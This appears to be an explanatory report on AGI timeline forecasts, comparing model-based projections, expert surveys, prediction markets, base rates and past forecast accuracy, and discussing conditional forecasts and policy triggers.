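| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point of capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

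The first date moves later if the surviving histories must also show only a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so they aren't fully independent. The February date also makes no allowance for error in the 1.7. Suppose someone fully believed the old model and so gave an acceleration this large a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise the 4% to only about 18%. The forecasters had other evidence and good reasons to doubt their model, so their own estimate shouldn't be 18%. But allowing for the chance that the acceleration isn't real would make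 the date later.

Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure, without reaching strong conclusions. They think one of the likelier causes is how the model handles coding when AI is close to the Automated Coder level. Until they find the cause, the February date comes from a model that they know has an important error.

The revision also went against their recent evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the two had helped write in 2025, and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%. In November they judged that the speed-up of research due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress on benchmarks and the speed-up of research are different quantities, so both findings could be right. Even so, the shift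 to 2027 depends heavily on a single report whose key evidence is secret.

### Chance and the date

Even a forecaster who knew the growth equation exactly could not predict a precise date if progress came in separate discoveries. Li and colleagues model this by letting ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor and makes later ideas arrive faster. Whether growth runs away still depends only on whether λ is greater than β, but chance affects when it happens.

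The table applies their formulas with ε = 0.39 and the same initial growth rate in each row.

| Each idea multiplies A by | Average time until A becomes infinite | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 16.4 months |

Random delays average out when progress comes in many small steps, so the total time stays close to the smooth equation's 16.65 months. But if progress depends on a few large steps, a long wait for the first one can delay all the rest. AI developers make both kinds of progress, with many small efficiency gains and an occasional large change, such as the introduction of reasoning models.

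Waiting for more evidence doesn't make the forecast more precise relative to the time remaining. With ideas that double A, the 90% range always runs from about half to 1.7 times the expected remaining time. That is 10 to 32 months when the expected time is 19 months, and one to three months when it is 1.9. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting then would give less than a 95% chance of being ready.

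The acceleration is also hard to notice in time. Under Li and colleagues' formula, an ideal observer who saw every small idea arrive would need about 45 of them to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5% error rate, which would take about ten of the 17 months. Real observers see only occasional model releases, and they don't know ε either. If ε might be very close to zero, the average waiting time becomes infinite even for someone certain that growth will eventually run away, so the median is more useful than the average.

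Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations and not forecasts of AI development.

### Would the gains reach every kind of work?

In the AI Futures Model, AI that surpasses top experts in virtually every field is a later milestone on the same path as a SAR. Tadepalli objects that many people with longer timelines dispute this step. They expect progress outside AI research to depend on things that better researchers can't quickly supply, such as data from other fields. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its report provides little evidence about whether they are right.

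Suppose AI needs six more years of research at today's pace to master some job, plus four nine-month rounds of trials in real workplaces, for a total of nine years. Making research ten times as fast would cut the six years to about seven months but leave the three years of trials, so the total would fall only to 3.6 years. If each round took a day, as it might in programming, the same speedup would cut the total from about six years to about seven months.

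Even without such delays, faster research would leave AI able to do some jobs years before others. If the pace doubled, a job that AI would have been able to do in three years would be 18 months away, and one that was twelve years away would still be six years away.

AI does only some parts of AI research well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge results. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep the overall pace of research slower than its measures of activity suggest. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

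Reliability is a further problem. Naam compares OpenAI's internal data with a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which works out to about 12 minutes. A system could sometimes finish a task that takes days and still fail one in five ordinary tasks that take 12 minutes. Naam discusses two objections, that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead.

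The best argument for broad gains is that automated researchers could find ways for AI to learn from much less experience. A person can train as a nurse in a few years, so it is possible to learn the job without millions of recorded shifts. If AI research produced systems that learned as efficiently, a shortage of data would matter far less, and gains could spread quickly from software to other work. If the research mainly produced better ways to train on problems whose answers a computer can check, a company might have a superhuman AI researcher for years before it had a competent AI nurse.

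## How good are surveys, forecasters and markets?

Nobody has a scaling curve for nursing or for managing a building project, but forecasters can still ask people when they expect AI to do such work. Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms rely on human judgment, so they can cover any task that someone can describe. Forecasters can also use base rates, without describing any tasks, by treating AGI as an ambitious invention and estimating how often such inventions succeed.

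### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll of AI experts in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys, including one in 2023 in which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers.

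Respondents can give a date for automated surgery without any benchmark to extrapolate. But AI researchers know more about AI than about surgery, and their dates can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

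The combined date also depends on how the organizers process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. According to AI Impacts, analysts then fit a probability curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps require judgment. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10%, 30% and 80%, the median is 30% but the mean is 40%.

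In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still expect AGI soon, if they thought researchers would find a new approach within a few years.

### A panel with scored questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Many of its questions will be settled within a few years, so the organizers can score the forecasts. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better,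 and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would give the 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.81.

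There is no test for whether AGI exists, so panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that it does. This approach covers tasks without a benchmark, because panelists can judge them directly, but it also requires panelists to predict their colleagues' opinions.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the paper presents as the probability of rapid progress. But if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose it, the average would still be 23%, even though they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

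The panel's answers can also imply an oddly sudden slowdown. In spring 2026, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that task length would double about every seven months through the end of 2026, then take almost three years to double. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown, but others probably didn't work out what their answers implied.

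### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass several tests. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine, and tests of robotics, expertise in many fields and intelligence. In the robotics test, the system must assemble a model car from instructions.

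The tests stand in for the many tasks that have no scaling curve. But a system that could do most office work wouldn't count as AGI until it could also assemble the car, and a system that passed every test might still do a manager's job poorly.

The median date has moved a great deal:

| When forecasters gave the estimate | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
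| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

The combined forecast also had a wide range. In October 2025, its middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how pessimism about AI agents that autumn turned to excitement within two months, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, for example, said in October that making agents work would take another decade, but by December he felt they were transforming his profession.

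*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a companion Metaculus question with less demanding criteria. In 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, but in July 2026 the question was still open and Metaculus forecasters expected September 2027. One missed median isn't much evidence of bias, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median date should be too early half the time.

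The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question. Its traders' expected year is about 2036, but this is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull far beyond the median. If the chances were 50% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 20% for 2060, the median would be 2030 and the mean would be 2037.

Traders on Manifold mostly use play money. Real money would give them a stronger reason to be accurate, but long waits distort prices. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 20 years is worth 38 cents today, so its price can't be read as a probability. Traders may also doubt that a payout would be worth much to them after AGI.

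### Base rates from past technologies

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and hadn't succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson treated each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was p and n years have since passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is

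m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Each failure lowers the estimate for the next trial. Davidson set p at about 1 in 300, based on the record of other ambitious projects, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. After 70 unsuccessful years, this gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years and a median arrival date in the 24th century.

Davidson thought research effort was often a better unit than calendar time. If the next ten years contain as much research as the previous 70, they count as 70 trials and the chance rises to 16%. He combined several such approaches and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

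The method doesn't need a curve for any task, but it also can't account for partial success, so it counts 2026 only as another year without AGI. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using other evidence, and there is now a great deal of such evidence.

### The current dates

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
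| The same survey | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A system that outperforms top professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
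| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system that passes the Turing, robotics and knowledge tests | April 2030 |
| Manifold | The same | 2036 (mean) |
| Davidson's base rates, 2021 | Software that does virtually any cognitive task | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |

Without that condition, the median LEAP expert's answers put a 50% chance of AGI at around 2057.

The Metaculus date is 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, even though only the Metaculus question requires robotics. LEAP's definition requires much broader ability, which may explain part of the gap. The forecasters also differ. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who follow AI closely are probably more likely to answer this question.

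The Metaculus date isn't independent of the forecasts in earlier sections. Its page lists the AI Futures Project's November update, which predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, among the main factors that could bring AGI sooner. If many forecasters moved their dates after reading that update, the two forecasts agree partly because one influenced the other, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

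### How past forecasts turned out

The table lists forecasts that Todd reviewed, the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and one prominent prediction by a company leader. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified test programming, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
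|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | Done by October 2026 | Too slow |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
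| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | No large effect | No large effect | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
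| AI smarter than any human, end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | Yes | No | Too fast |

(Todd dates the three-hour result to April. METR added it to its chart on May 8, three days before LEAP's survey closed.)

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He himself had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. On a test where scores double at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal larger ones later.

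Mathematics was the largest surprise. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between problems with known answers and original research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Company leaders, by contrast, mostly expected progress too soon. According to Todd, what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them wrong. The correct one was that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe company leaders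 in general.

Some of these misses were narrow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that, by Anthropic's own figure, AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site also counts this as wrong, although Wiblin reports that tens of thousands of programmers came to find agents really useful that December. Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 was much further off.

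*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Why a good score isn't enough

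Success on benchmark questions doesn't show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis were mostly early in their AI careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores mean for ordinary work. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI will take several more decades. Erdil's view is compatible with rapid progress on benchmarks, so such progress is only weak evidence against it.

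The benchmark results also aren't independent. The same improvement in a model can raise its scores in programming, mathematics and computer use, so several accurate forecasts may reflect one good guess about the overall pace of progress. These forecasts covered only one year, and long-range AGI forecasts can't be scored yet because none has come true.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that progress can be uneven even when the average prediction is good. In January 2026, she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She scored the forecasts that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

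| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Organizing events | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
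| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026: done | Write a publishable paper from scratch: done in spirit |

Her probabilities implied that AI should complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had completed about three easier tasks and one harder one, so her totals look sensible, but she had badly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

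Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this had to raise her probability of much more extreme progress, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The wedding is closer to the work AGI would have to do, since it involves many people, changing plans and mistakes that are hard to undo.

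The 421 forecasters also made predictions about AI's real-world effects. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting it to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, when it actually reached $30.4 billion. The higher revenue is some evidence against the view that AI was improving on tests without becoming more useful. But the forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

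### Forecasts with conditions attached

A single date doesn't help a government decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the date would change with different investment, policies or diplomatic agreements. Some forecasts are already conditional. The AI Futures Project's August dates, for example, assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus users also vote on what would hasten or delay AGI, such as a collapse in funding or strong regulation, but the votes don't show how large each effect would be.

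Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, because governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast. In this made-up example, progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments limit training | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 with limits | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 without limits | 60% | 10% |

The limits make AGI less likely in both columns. But a forecaster should put the chance of AGI at 33% if governments impose limits and 20% if they don't, because governments are more likely to impose limits when progress is fast. To measure a policy's effect, the question has to specify the same pace of progress before the decision in both cases.

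Forecasters can also predict intermediate milestones, which they can check sooner. A milestone is most useful if people who expect AGI at different times disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks early and late AGI are equally likely, and AI then passes a benchmark. If it had a 90% chance of passing if AGI is early and an 80% chance if AGI is late, the probability of early AGI rises only from 50% to 53%. If those chances were 90% and 20%, the probability rises to 82%.

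Running a business might be such a milestone. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, and finds that AI still struggles with this work. He considers the gap between well-specified tasks and messy ones one of the main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

### Triggers instead of a date

Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They would also match the evidence to the decision, using new capabilities to guide safety measures and changes in the labor market to guide help for workers.

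Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree now on what to do if AI reaches a certain level of capability. The level that triggers a response can also differ between kinds of work, so a government could respond to automated programming without waiting for automated nursing.

But a trigger needs as precise a definition as AGI does. At METR's latest pace, the 50% time horizon for software would reach two working weeks around May 2027. If the trigger required 80% success, it wouldn't be met until early 2028. The second trigger depends on data held by AI companies, and Sarma and colleagues expect the companies to be reluctant to share it. Companies would also have a reason to underreport automation if they knew that a trigger would bring new restrictions.

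The more serious objection is that a trigger may come too late. It has to occur early enough to leave time for people to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. If these steps take 3, 6 and 24 months, the warning has to come 33 months ahead. On a scale that grows exponentially,

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(warning time / doubling time)

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger should be 76 hours, which AI hasn't reached. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be about 3.5 hours, which AI passed in 2025.

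Setting the trigger therefore requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and an error in that forecast can use up the whole warning period. Sarma and colleagues want governments to follow several indicators continuously, because annual reviews would be too slow if progress is rapid, but frequent monitoring shortens only the first of the three steps. Triggers work best for responses that take weeks, such as restricting access to a model. Responses that take years, such as training inspectors or building secure data centers, have to start before anyone knows whether the early dates are right.
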